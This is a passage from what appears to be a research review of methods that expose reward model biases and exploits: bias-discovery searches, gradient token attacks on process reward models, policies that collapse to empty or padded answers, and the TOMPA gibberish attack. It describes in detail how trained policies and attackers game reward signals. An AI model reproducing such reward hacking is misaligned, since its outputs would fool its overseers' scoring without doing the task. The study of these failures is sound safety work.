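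Wang and colleagues suspected that the bias toward fake quotations was part of a broader one. They tested their own hypothesis, about specific, subtly false details, and found a score change of 2.52, with a win rate of 0.16. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that change corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93%. The search had therefore found a real bias but described it too narrowly, and a developer who trained only against fake quotations could leave most of it in place.

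Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model on benchmarks with known answers, but only for biases they had chosen in advance. A fixed list would have included triple spacing only if someone had already thought of it.

### Testing recall with planted biases

To estimate how many biases the search missed, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward features that they could detect with simple text patterns: openings such as "Sure", section headers and lists. They used one reward model as both target and judge, adding a fixed bonus for the feature to the target's score and subtracting the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to simulate the effects of other features.

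The proposer often named the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Its success depended more on how common the feature was than on the amount of noise. It did best when a substantial share of the responses had the feature and a substantial share didn't, since a feature that is always present or always absent can't explain a difference in scores.

From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, but the evidence for that is weak. Each point in the test rests on ten trials, and the test covers only the first proposals, not the later rounds that led to triple spacing. A language model might also suggest the planted features whatever the scores were, which could explain why extra noise did so little harm. Planting an odd preference, such as one for sentences with an even number of words, would make the test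 harder.

### Learning from a judge's explanations

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, look for unknown biases in language models that judge pairs of answers. Their method starts with seven known biases, including a preference for long answers and one for appeals to authority. It works in rounds:

1. A second model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of the known biases.
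2. The target judge chooses between the answers and explains its choice.
3. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more errors.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases behind them and merges similar ones.
5. The teacher applies each new bias to the worse answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with objectively correct labels. A bias joins the list if the judge then makes more errors than before.

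The hypotheses therefore come from the judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues derive their hypotheses from differences in score, a method that would also work on an ordinary reward model that doesn't output explanations.

Lai and colleagues report 14 to 48 biases for each of seven judges, and an average rise in error rate of 6.9 percentage points. The counts are probably too high, because any rise is enough to confirm a bias. For the judge Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The judge's error rate on the unaltered pairs ranged from 36.6% to 37.1% across rounds, so the rise could easily be noise. The list for that judge also includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias".

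Much of the measured effect may also come from length. On a different benchmark, rewriting the worse answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about their original length. For a Mistral judge, the rise shrank from 20.0 percentage points to 1.4. Lai and colleagues take the remaining rise as evidence that length isn't the main cause, but the figures are at least as consistent with length being the main cause, unless cutting the answers also removed the features under test.

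Biases found in one judge transferred to others. Lai and colleagues took ten biases found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, applied them to JudgeBench, and kept the altered pairs that fooled a larger model whichever answer came first. GPT-4o chose wrongly on 74.7% of the final set, compared with 36.7% of the original pairs, and the error rates of four other strong judges rose too. Selecting pairs this way exaggerates how often such answers would fool a judge in practice, but the results suggest that quite different judges share weaknesses.

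### Training a model to propose hypotheses

*RewardExplainer* replaces the evolving list with a small, trained language model. Given two responses and which one the target prefers, the model names features that might explain the preference. Training starts from explanations written by GPT-4o and then uses the results of experiments on the target.

To test a feature, a rewriter adds it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Features that pass both tests become preferred examples for training, and an equal number of features that fail either test become rejected examples. This training builds the results into the model's weights, so the model can explain a new pair of responses without another search.

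After training, 38% to 48% of the proposed features passed both tests, depending on the target and the size of the explaining model. Without this training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's features passed. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% would pass by chance. The training helps, but more than half of the features still fail, so each one needs testing before use.

The study treats a feature as a potential bias only if it passes both tests and comes from a pair on which the target disagreed with human annotators. This uses human judgement without requiring new annotation. However, the annotators judged whole responses. If the target scored a well-organized answer higher because it failed to detect a factual error, the study could wrongly treat clear organization as a potential bias.

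The study tested its hypotheses by retraining RM-Mistral-7B, one of the targets, on rejected responses rewritten to include the suspected features. The model's score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.22 to 78.70. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.22, so the discovered features account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

### When a rewrite changes more than one thing

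All three methods depend on rewriting, and when an edit changes two features, the change in score can be attributed to the wrong one. In an example from *RewardExplainer*, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the feature being tested is answering directly before giving context. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused response, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original response had suggested that cattle might have wings, so the edit also made the answer more accurate.

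The results for Skywork-V2-8B have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues print three randomly chosen pairs for each of five biases. For three of those biases, in eight of the nine original responses, the assistant only refuses to help or says it can't provide or verify the information. One reads "I can't help with that", and the rewriter added a sentence recommending a mental health professional to anyone in distress. The rewriter was told to keep the length about the same, but this edit more than tripled it.

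The reward model may therefore score a bare refusal higher when almost anything is added to it. If so, the higher scores for invented quotations, mental health advice and descriptions of how wrongdoers get caught may partly reflect one bias instead of three. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length would help separate these explanations. This objection applies less to the broader test of false details, because the rewriter had instructions not to change whether the response refused.

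Using three rewriters catches only some errors. Wang and colleagues check the reward model and the judge separately, so a hypothesis can pass each check with a different pair of rewriters. This happened with 2 of the 10 confirmed biases. For one of them, encouraging conspiracy believers to document their observations, only GPT-5-mini's versions both clearly raised the reward model's score and clearly did worse with the judge. GPT-5-mini was also the only rewriter used during the search, so the search may have selected features that depend on how that model writes.

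### What the judge and the proposer leave out

This search misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, just as Adv-RM misses faults shared by two reward models. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of judge probably matters little, since people can see from the examples that the biases are undesirable. The examples support the biases on the list, but they don't show whether the judge excluded others. The transfer between judges in *BIASSCOPE* gives some reason to think that such excluded biases exist.

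The proposer also limits the search, because it can suggest only features that it can put into words. Lai and colleagues found many biases with names from human psychology, such as confirmation bias, hindsight bias and moral licensing. Another label, speciesism, described a judge's decision that a pufferfish was unfit for public office. These labels may reflect the teacher's vocabulary more than the causes of the judge's mistakes.

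When Lai and colleagues started from a different set of known biases, five social ones such as racial and gender stereotypes, the method still mostly returned biases about detail, complexity and reasoning. They suggest that social biases have little effect on these judges. But the result could also occur if the teacher tends to explain mistakes in terms of detail, complexity and reasoning.

Some errors may have no useful description. Wang and colleagues could describe triple spacing in four words, but a reward model might overrate a particular combination of tokens that no general sentence covers, such as the gibberish that other models in the Skywork family score too highly.

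## Gradient search and policy training on the same process reward models, 2026

Gradient searches, attacker policies and evolutionary searches have mostly been run against different scorers, so differences in their results may come from the scorers rather than the searches. Tiwari and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the same small group of process reward models with fixed edits, gradient search and ordinary policy training. One of these models withstood the gradient search but failed almost immediately under policy training.

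Tiwari and colleagues tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The reward is the last step's estimated chance of success for the Skywork models and the lowest step score for the Qwen model. The team used fixed edits, gradient search and policy training on Qwen-7B, but left out policy training for Skywork-7B and fixed edits for Skywork-1.5B.

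### Fixed edits

Tiwari and colleagues used fixed edits, which require no search. They had GPT-4o alter math solutions from ProcessBench, a dataset in which people have marked the first error in each solution, in eight ways. Four kinds of edit changed only the wording, and the other four damaged the solution or its fit with the problem, for example by changing the numbers in the question or adding a false assumption.

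The changes in wording moved the average reward by at most 0.04. Among the damaging edits, changing the numbers lowered the average reward by 0.85 on Qwen-7B and 0.45 on Skywork-7B, while adding an assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively. For solutions paired with the wrong question, the paper's text and summary statistics conflict. According to the text, Skywork-7B reliably penalized the mismatch, with most changes near −0.8, and Qwen-7B mostly missed it. But in the summary statistics, the average reward fell by only 0.20 on Skywork-7B and 0.32 on Qwen-7B.

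Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues offer some support in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. They separated the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM into features and found that 80% of the reasoning features they analysed responded to things like whitespace and punctuation. However, that percentage doesn't measure how much those features influence the score, and a pure fluency detector would not have lowered its score by 0.85 when the numbers in the question changed.

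The finding that wording has little effect on the models' scores also depends on the edits tried. Tiwari and colleagues reordered phrases within a step, which hardly changed the scores. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, reordered whole steps where the logic allowed it and found that a Skywork process reward model was strongly sensitive to the change.

### Gradient search for added tokens

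Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for a single token sequence that raised the average reward of eight flawed solutions to 2024 AIME problems. They then added the same sequence to eight solutions to 2025 problems. The search used Gumbel-softmax relaxation with a gradually increasing penalty on spread-out probabilities, which pushed each position towards a single token.

For the Skywork models, the researchers put the added tokens at the end, where they could directly determine the last score. That would not work under Qwen-7B's minimum rule, so for that model they put the tokens between the question and the solution, where the tokens could affect the scores of all later steps.

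The search produced these average rewards with 100 tokens:

| Scorer | 2024 solutions, no tokens | 2024 solutions, best result | 2025 solutions, no tokens | 2025 solutions, tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The result for Skywork-1.5B is convincing despite the small sample. The eight held-out scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.924, so none can be below 0.39, which means the tokens worked at least moderately well on every held-out solution. Shorter sequences raised the held-out average less, to 0.529 with 50 tokens and 0.335 with one. A single freely chosen embedding vector also raised the training reward substantially, but no text corresponds to such a vector.

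The tokens were typically formatting and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". A scorer that has learned to associate confident conclusions with success might well give higher scores to text containing such words. If so, an attacker might get much of the gain by writing connectors by hand. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a comparison between handwritten connectors and the tokens found with gradients.

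The changes on the two 7B models are too small to interpret with eight solutions and one random seed. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Skywork-7B's greater size provides some protection. That may be right, but size doesn't explain why the search's best training reward with one added token was 0.222, below the 0.287 that the solutions received with no added tokens.

### Did Qwen-7B resist, or did the optimizer fail?

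The search was meant to raise Qwen-7B's reward for eight flawed solutions, but it lowered the average by at least 0.22. The solutions averaged 0.658 before the search, and the best averages it reached were 0.355 with one token, 0.354 with 50 and 0.437 with 100. Tiwari and colleagues write that Qwen-7B "resists optimization entirely", but these training rewards suggest a problem with the search procedure instead.

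The search had to insert a fixed number of tokens, so it could not return the original text, and a score slightly below 0.658 would be unsurprising. But 100 tokens are enough for a harmless remark about working carefully, which probably wouldn't lower the score by 0.22. The optimizer may not have found such text.

Another measurement fits this explanation. They perturbed the token sequences and calculated the volume under the resulting reward surface, which is larger when the reward stays high. For 100 tokens on Qwen-7B, the volume was 1.57 around the optimized sequence and 0.42 around a random one. Random text in that position apparently lowers the score a lot. The search found text that scored much better than random text, but not better than the unaltered solution.

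The choice of optimizer also matters. GCG far outperformed a Gumbel-softmax method in tests by Zou and colleagues, so it is an obvious second method to try, although their task was different. When searching for a single token, the researchers could also have found the true maximum by scoring every token in the vocabulary.

A gradient search can miss exploits that exist. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found in classification experiments that models trained with reinforcement learning had less stable gradient directions, which made gradient attacks less effective. The experiments did not include process reward models, so they show only one way a gradient search can fail.

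Shihab and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores without optimizing anything, by inserting redundant steps that restated or checked earlier work. The score rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. This rate doesn't account for scores that fell, so the average change could be much smaller.

Their result may also depend on how they combined the step scores. Their theoretical analysis of inserted steps assumes an average. If four original steps average 0.6 and two inserted steps average 0.9, the average of all six is 0.7, a rise of about 17% with the original scores unchanged. Under the minimum rule, the inserted steps could raise the overall score only by raising the score of the worst original step. The experiment casts doubt on the claim that inserted text can't inflate Qwen-7B's scores, but doesn't settle it for the minimum rule.

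Qwen-7B was already overrating some of the eight flawed solutions before the search began. Their lowest step scores averaged 0.658, so at least three of those scores must have been above 0.5.

### Policy training on the same scorers

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems with each scorer's output as the only reward. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt.

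On Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3 to 4%. On Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The low accuracy is only weak evidence against the scorers. AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, and no comparison run rewarded correct answers, so even a perfect scorer might not have raised accuracy much. The stronger evidence is that the scorers gave high ratings to answers that were almost all wrong.

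To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics and scored them again. If the higher reward came from better reasoning, rephrasing should not have lowered it.

The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 after rephrasing. Training therefore added 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169, or 43% of that gain. The paper attributes this share to style.

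The 43% is a rough estimate, because the test doesn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. If rephrasing lowers the scores of solutions in general, part of the 0.169 isn't due to training. The fixed edits suggest this effect is small, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the average reward by only 0.02, but that result is for Skywork-7B.

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because the policy's answers remained almost entirely wrong. Some of this gain could come from the number of steps and the general appearance of elaborate working, which rephrasing probably leaves mostly unchanged.

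Among the fixed edits, rephrasing had about eight times as large an effect on the trained policy's solutions as on ordinary ones. The difference in model size may explain some of this, but training may also have found wording that the scorer overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. If so, a test on ordinary solutions would miss the weakness.

### Why the policy succeeded where the tokens failed

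The gradient search on Qwen-7B had to leave the flawed solution in place. Suppose the solution's steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.15 and 0.60. The reward is the lowest step score, 0.15. Inserting an opening that scores 1.0 doesn't change the reward unless it also changes how the model scores the third step. A policy can write only the opening, which raises the reward to 1.0.

The scorer arguably worked as intended. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the labels for such models record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. A sentence announcing that one will solve the problem contains no errors, but it is a mistake to treat that as success.

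A Skywork scorer should be less vulnerable to an empty opening, because it estimates the chance of eventual success. On a problem a small model almost never solves, that chance is low after one sentence. To get a high reward, the policy needs an ending that looks successful. This is consistent with the elaborate but wrong solutions it learned to write.

The empty opening was also easy to find through policy training. Chat models often start mathematical answers with such a sentence, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it, while the token search had to build its text from the whole vocabulary.

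The two searches differed in what they could change as well as in how they looked for improvements, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning is a stronger search than gradient descent. A gradient search that could write the entire answer in 100 tokens could have produced the empty opening, and a policy that could only add text before a fixed, flawed solution might have failed as the gradient search did. Tiwari and colleagues did not run either experiment.

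A failed search therefore shows only that one optimizer, with a particular budget, found no exploit among the texts it could produce. Any of those limits could explain why the search failed on Qwen-7B. Someone who ran only the gradient search would have judged Qwen-7B the safest of the three models and been badly wrong about how safe it was to use in training. The same caution applies to Skywork-7B, which did fairly well against the token search but was never tested against a trained policy.

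### The same collapse on other scorers

Other researchers have seen policies collapse in the same way, including with scorers that work well for best-of-n sampling. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their own process reward model on human step labels. With best-of-1,024 sampling, it raised accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6%. Choosing the most common answer reached 57.4%.

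Policy training on the same scorer also went well at first. Using an objective close to the minimum rule, Cheng and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%. But at step 270, correctness fell sharply while the process reward rose. The policy had begun to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. A developer who stopped training at step 200 would not have seen this, so a successful run of the same search can be too short to reveal an exploit.

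Cheng and colleagues blame the scorer's left-to-right reading. Each step's score depends only on the text up to that point, so the scorer can't penalize an answer for ending too soon. When they rewarded the sum of the step scores instead, training collapsed after 25 training steps because the policy could collect reward for preliminary thinking without solving the problem.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that two scorers can perform almost equally under one search and differently under another. The paper compares two scorers built from the same language model and the same solutions. One learned from human step labels, and the other, without labels, from a language model's probabilities that steps were correct. With best-of-8 sampling, their average accuracies on three benchmarks were nearly identical, at 60.0%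 and 60.1%.

In policy training, the scorer with human labels led all three policy models to give empty or extremely short answers. One collapsed within 50 iterations, and combining the process reward with a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the scorer without labels, two of the models completed training and showed no sign of this behaviour. The third eventually began writing one sensible step and stopping. For one equation, it stated the two cases to consider, solved neither, and received a reward of 0.99.

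The empty answers received only about 0.65 from the scorer with human labels, which helps explain why best-of-8 didn't expose the problem. Best-of-8 passes over an empty answer if just one real solution scores higher, whereas policy training raises the average reward. Suppose each step of a real solution independently has a 10% chance of scoring below 0.65. The lowest step score in a ten-step solution then has a 65% chance of being below 0.65, so an empty answer outscores most real solutions. But the chance that eight real solutions all score below 0.65 is only about 3%.

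Gadetsky and colleagues also tested whether the training method or the labels explained the difference between the scorers. They trained another scorer by ordinary supervised learning, but on labels generated by the scorer that had learned without human labels. The empty answers disappeared, which suggests the labels were responsible. The new policy instead put its whole solution into one long step. They count this as reward hacking, but the example they print is complete and correct, so it isn't a case of a bad answer getting a high score.

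These two studies reproduce the policy collapse with different scorers and several random seeds, so the collapse is much more credible than the gradient results. Neither study includes a gradient search, so they don't test whether Qwen-7B would withstand a better gradient search.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a generative scorer, a language model that writes out its judgement, might avoid the problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) shows that reading the whole response isn't enough. Without strict rules on the format of answers, policies reached a reward of 1.0 from such scorers within 50 to 100 steps. After attempting the real problem, the policy added a different, already solved problem, and the scorer gave the whole response full marks. Using the minimum step score can reward stopping early, and using the average can reward padding. When the average made up 40% of the reward, one solution grew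 from 19 steps to 39, with simple additions spread over several steps.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained policies to carry out tasks over many actions, using a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts. Process reward on validation data kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining scorers with complementary weaknesses, and this result suggests that training scorers on separate data may not make their weaknesses different enough.

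## Searches that leave natural language, 2025 to 2026

Almost all of a reward model's possible inputs are strings that no chat model would write. The policies that collapsed on process reward models still wrote ordinary phrases. Gradient search can find the stranger strings if the weights are available, and two newer searches can find them using only the scores. One scores every possible one-token answer. The other trains an attacker and scrambles the words it writes before the reward model scores them.

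### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* introduced exhaustive token search. The researchers had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each score every token in its own vocabulary as the complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji and control tokens.

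Scoring every one-token answer to a prompt takes about 256,000 scores for a reward model built on Gemma, Google's family of open language models. That is the same number as 1,000 steps of GCG with 256 candidates each. A model built on Meta's Llama 3 needs about half as many. Because the search tries every token, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers to that prompt. This guarantee doesn't extend to longer answers, because scoring every two-token answer would take about 65 billion scores for a Gemma-based model.

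Two models from the same developer produced different lists. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", while the Llama-based model gave its highest, 3.36, to "freedom". The Gemma-based model also scored "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own, slightly above "wonder". Its lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model's lowest scores went mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse", at −11.43, but "homosexuals" scored nearly as low, at −11.31. The researchers suspect that preference data mentions some groups disproportionately often in rejected responses, which teaches the model to penalize the groups' names.

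The question has no correct answer, so a high score for "freedom" isn't an exploit. Two further comparisons come closer to a gold judgement. In one, the researchers asked for the worst thing ever as well as the best. The same word shouldn't be a good answer to both, but "sonder" scored high on both, as did evasions such as "depends".

The other comparison used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The average rank correlation between the reward models and these users was 0.29, meaning they ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way. On average, any two of the reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. One model ranked "Sports bra" first. The users ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. The site's users aren't a representative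 sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so some of the disagreement may not be due to flaws in the models.

The models also tended to give common words higher scores. After allowing for whether a word was positive or negative, this effect was significant in five of the ten models on the "greatest" question and in eight on the "worst" question. People's preferences don't obviously explain it, and the researchers suspect it comes from the language model each reward model was built from.

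### Tracing the preferred words to the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up that suspicion in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Using the same ten reward models, they extended the search to 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad. They summarized the rankings with psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

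On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

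Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models when they compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns from the lists. It appeared in both the chat versions and the pretrained-only versions. They then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward model. Training with a KL penalty multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so the ratio of two models' probabilities can be used to infer the reward that would turn one into the other.

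Reading it this way creates a problem with rare tokens. Suppose Gemma gives a code fragment a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁸. The logarithm of the ratio is 9.2, a huge implied reward for a token that neither model will ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted difference = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The code fragment now gets about 0.00000005. A word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.3 has a much smaller log ratio, 1.1, but a weighted difference of 0.22. By this measure, the token that Llama most favoured over Gemma was "Freedom". Apart from a formatting mark, the one that Gemma most favoured over Llama was "Love".

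These comparisons show only a correlation, since the reward models built on Llama might also have been trained differently. Christian and colleagues therefore trained new reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. In a separate series, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference substantially. A model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, still differed from the other two after that much data.

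If two reward models trained on the same comparisons rank answers differently, something other than the annotators' preferences affects at least one model's rankings. The experiment can't show which model is wrong, or whether the inherited preference would persist in a long answer with many other features. But it identifies a source of error that cleaning the preference data wouldn't remove.

### Scrambling the attacker's words

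An exhaustive search can't handle long answers, and an attacker trained from a chat model usually begins with fluent ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* combines a trained attacker with a way out of natural language, in a method called the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA). It works as follows:

1. The attacker, an ordinary chat model with 8 billion parameters, writes eight responses to a prompt.
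2. A fixed mapping replaces each token in a response with another token.
3. A tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens, turns the new tokens into a string.
4. The target reward model reads the original prompt with this string and returns a score.
5. GRPO makes the responses that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely. There is no KL penalty.

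The researchers tried two mappings. The identity mapping kept each token's number but applied it to a different model's vocabulary, where it usually stood for something unrelated. In the other mapping, the attacker and the target shared a vocabulary, and the researchers shuffled the numbers randomly once before training, leaving a few special tokens in place.

Suppose the shuffle turns "the" into "LoginPage", "dog" into "jetzt" and "barked" into a semicolon. When the attacker writes "the dog barked", the target receives "LoginPage jetzt ;". If this response scores better than the attacker's others, training makes the attacker more likely to write "the dog barked". The search needs only the scores, not the text the target received.

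Without the mapping, an attacker at the start of training samples almost only fluent text, so it has no scores for other text to learn from. The mapping turns this fluent text into nonsense from the first step. It changes only which strings are easy to sample. Because the mapping is a shuffle that can be undone, the attacker could in principle still produce any string, including good English.

Ordinary sampling from a normal policy would practically never produce the string that Kwa and colleagues found by token search. Llama's log-probability for the string was about −1,340 in a context of 133 tokens, or about −10 per token. This means that each next token had, on average, a chance of roughly one in 24,000.

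Producing nonsense also removes the need for a gold judgement. Bukharin and colleagues needed a second reward model to steer their attacker away from good answers. TOMPA can maximize the proxy reward alone because its attacker's output is worthless unless training happens to produce English through the mapping, and the printed examples show no sign of that.

### What the scrambled attacker found

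The researchers targeted two of Liu and colleagues' reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, and its Qwen-based counterpart, which ranked sixth. For training, they used 10,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and they tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. An attempt succeeded if it scored higher than the answer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to the same prompt. As a control, they scored sequences of 2,048 random tokens.

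| Target | Text scored | Mean score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Llama-based | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Llama-based | Identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Llama-based | Random shuffle | +43.78 | 100% |
| Qwen-based | GPT-5 answers | +8.12 | – |
| Qwen-based | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Qwen-based | Identity mapping | +16.86 | 97.9% |
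| Qwen-based | Random shuffle | +14.81 | 92.9% |

These are clearly exploits. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response was a jumble of German, Turkish, Chinese and code that kept repeating "LoginPage" and "jetzt". The Qwen-based model scored it 15.56 and GPT-5's story 14.38. The errors were far larger on the Llama-based model, where even the identity mapping's average score was 16 points above GPT-5's. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap that large predicts that people would prefer the gibberish by about ten million to one.

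The random tokens' scores show that the reward models rate most nonsense poorly, so the attacker had to find exceptions. At the start of training, its average score was about −17 on the Llama-based model and −15 on the Qwen-based one, well below the average for random tokens, so the mapping alone gave it no advantage. In one run against the Llama-based model, the average rose slowly for about 500 training steps and then rapidly, passing GPT-5's average within 1,500.

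The attacker then wrote much the same thing every time. With the identity mapping on the Llama-based model, the lowest-scoring of eight responses to a prompt averaged 32.16 and the highest-scoring averaged 35.01. Failures also clustered by prompt. With the shuffle on the Qwen-based model, 57 of 800 responses failed, and at least 48 of them came from six prompts for which all eight responses failed. Drawing more responses from the same attacker would probably add few successes. Like the "invisible" questions that Perez and colleagues' attacker wrote for a chatbot, these responses reveal a weakness but give little idea of how many others exist.

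The high scores depended on almost the whole response. When the researchers cut responses short, both reward models gave low or negative scores to versions with fewer than 1,024 tokens. The Llama-based model's score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens but exceeded 30 at the full 2,048. The researchers attribute this to a failure that depends on length. The cause could instead be the missing ending, since a reward model computes its score at the last token and every cut removes the end of the response. Deleting 256 tokens from the middle would help separate these explanations.

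### Two versions of the attack

The first version of TOMPA fed the attacker's token IDs directly into the reward model without first converting them to text. This requires more access than submitting text and reading the score, and it allows inputs that no text can produce. For example, the reward model might receive "th" and "e" as separate tokens, though a tokenizer would normally turn "the" into a single token. A high score for such a sequence could be a fault that no user or policy could trigger through text.

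In the first version, the attacker's vocabulary was also larger than that of the Llama-based target, so the researchers replaced every token number beyond the target's range with the highest valid one. The highest numbers in Llama 3's vocabulary belong to tokens reserved for future use, which may partly explain why reserved tokens dominated the highest-scoring responses.

The later version converts the tokens to text before the target scores them, which answers the objection about impossible inputs. However, both versions report the same average scores for the identity mapping, to two decimal places, and the same averages for random tokens on the Qwen-based model. Converting 2,048 random tokens to text and back would almost never give the same sequence, so at least some of these figures probably come from the original runs. The random shuffle results are new in the later version, so they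 are better evidence that real text can get such scores.

### Whether ordinary training could reach the gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* concludes that these failures show a fundamental vulnerability in using reward models as optimization targets. One objection is that real training starts from a fluent model and usually penalizes KL divergence, so it would never produce anything like this text. Evidence supports both positions, partly because they concern different kinds of training.

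The case against these responses' relevance is strongest for the optimal policy under KL-penalized training. To dominate that policy, a response needs a score lead of about β times its improbability in nats, where β is the penalty strength. The largest average lead over GPT-5 in these experiments was 26.3 points, which at β = 0.1 offsets 263 nats, or about 26 tokens as unlikely as those in Kwa and colleagues' string. The responses here ran to about 2,048 tokens. Their repetition makes later tokens easier to predict, but even at one nat per token their improbability would be about 2,048 nats, far more than the lead could offset.

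By the same calculation, a weaker penalty could change the answer. If a response had a log-probability of −1,340, a lead of 26.3 points would be enough once β fell below about 0.02. TOMPA has no such penalty, so it doesn't penalize improbable text at all. These thresholds are rough, since they combine one model's scores with another model's probabilities, and reward models differ in scale. But they show that a KL penalty protects against gibberish only in proportion to its strength, and that a scorer with larger errors needs a stronger penalty.

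Kwa and colleagues' best string scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average response, but they allowed that a stronger search might find worse cases. TOMPA's much larger leads, on different reward models, suggest they were right. These leads don't show that the errors are heavy-tailed in the sense Kwa and colleagues' theorem requires, because the theorem concerns how often a fluent starting model produces extreme scores, and TOMPA measures only how extreme the scores can get. Calculating the probability of TOMPA's strings under an ordinary chat model would help connect the two.

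Weakening the penalty wouldn't ensure that training found the gibberish, because these strings are far rarer than the one-in-a-million exploit, which training was already unlikely to sample. Training could reach them gradually only if partial gibberish scored better than good prose, and the shortened responses scored badly at most lengths. However, training didn't follow the path of these shortened responses, so their scores don't rule out a better path.

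*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some experimental support for the idea that policies can miss behaviours a judge overrates because those behaviours are rare. The researchers biased a language-model judge towards certain words, a format, a tone or self-praise, then trained policies on its scores, using two datasets for each bias. In two of the eight combinations, the policy never exploited the bias. The researchers suggest that the favoured behaviour was too rare in those datasets and that training might have found it with many more steps. If policies can miss an unusual tone or format, they should be much less likely to find 2,000 tokens of multilingual gibberish. However, the rarity explanation is still a hypothesis, and none of the biases tested favoured gibberish.

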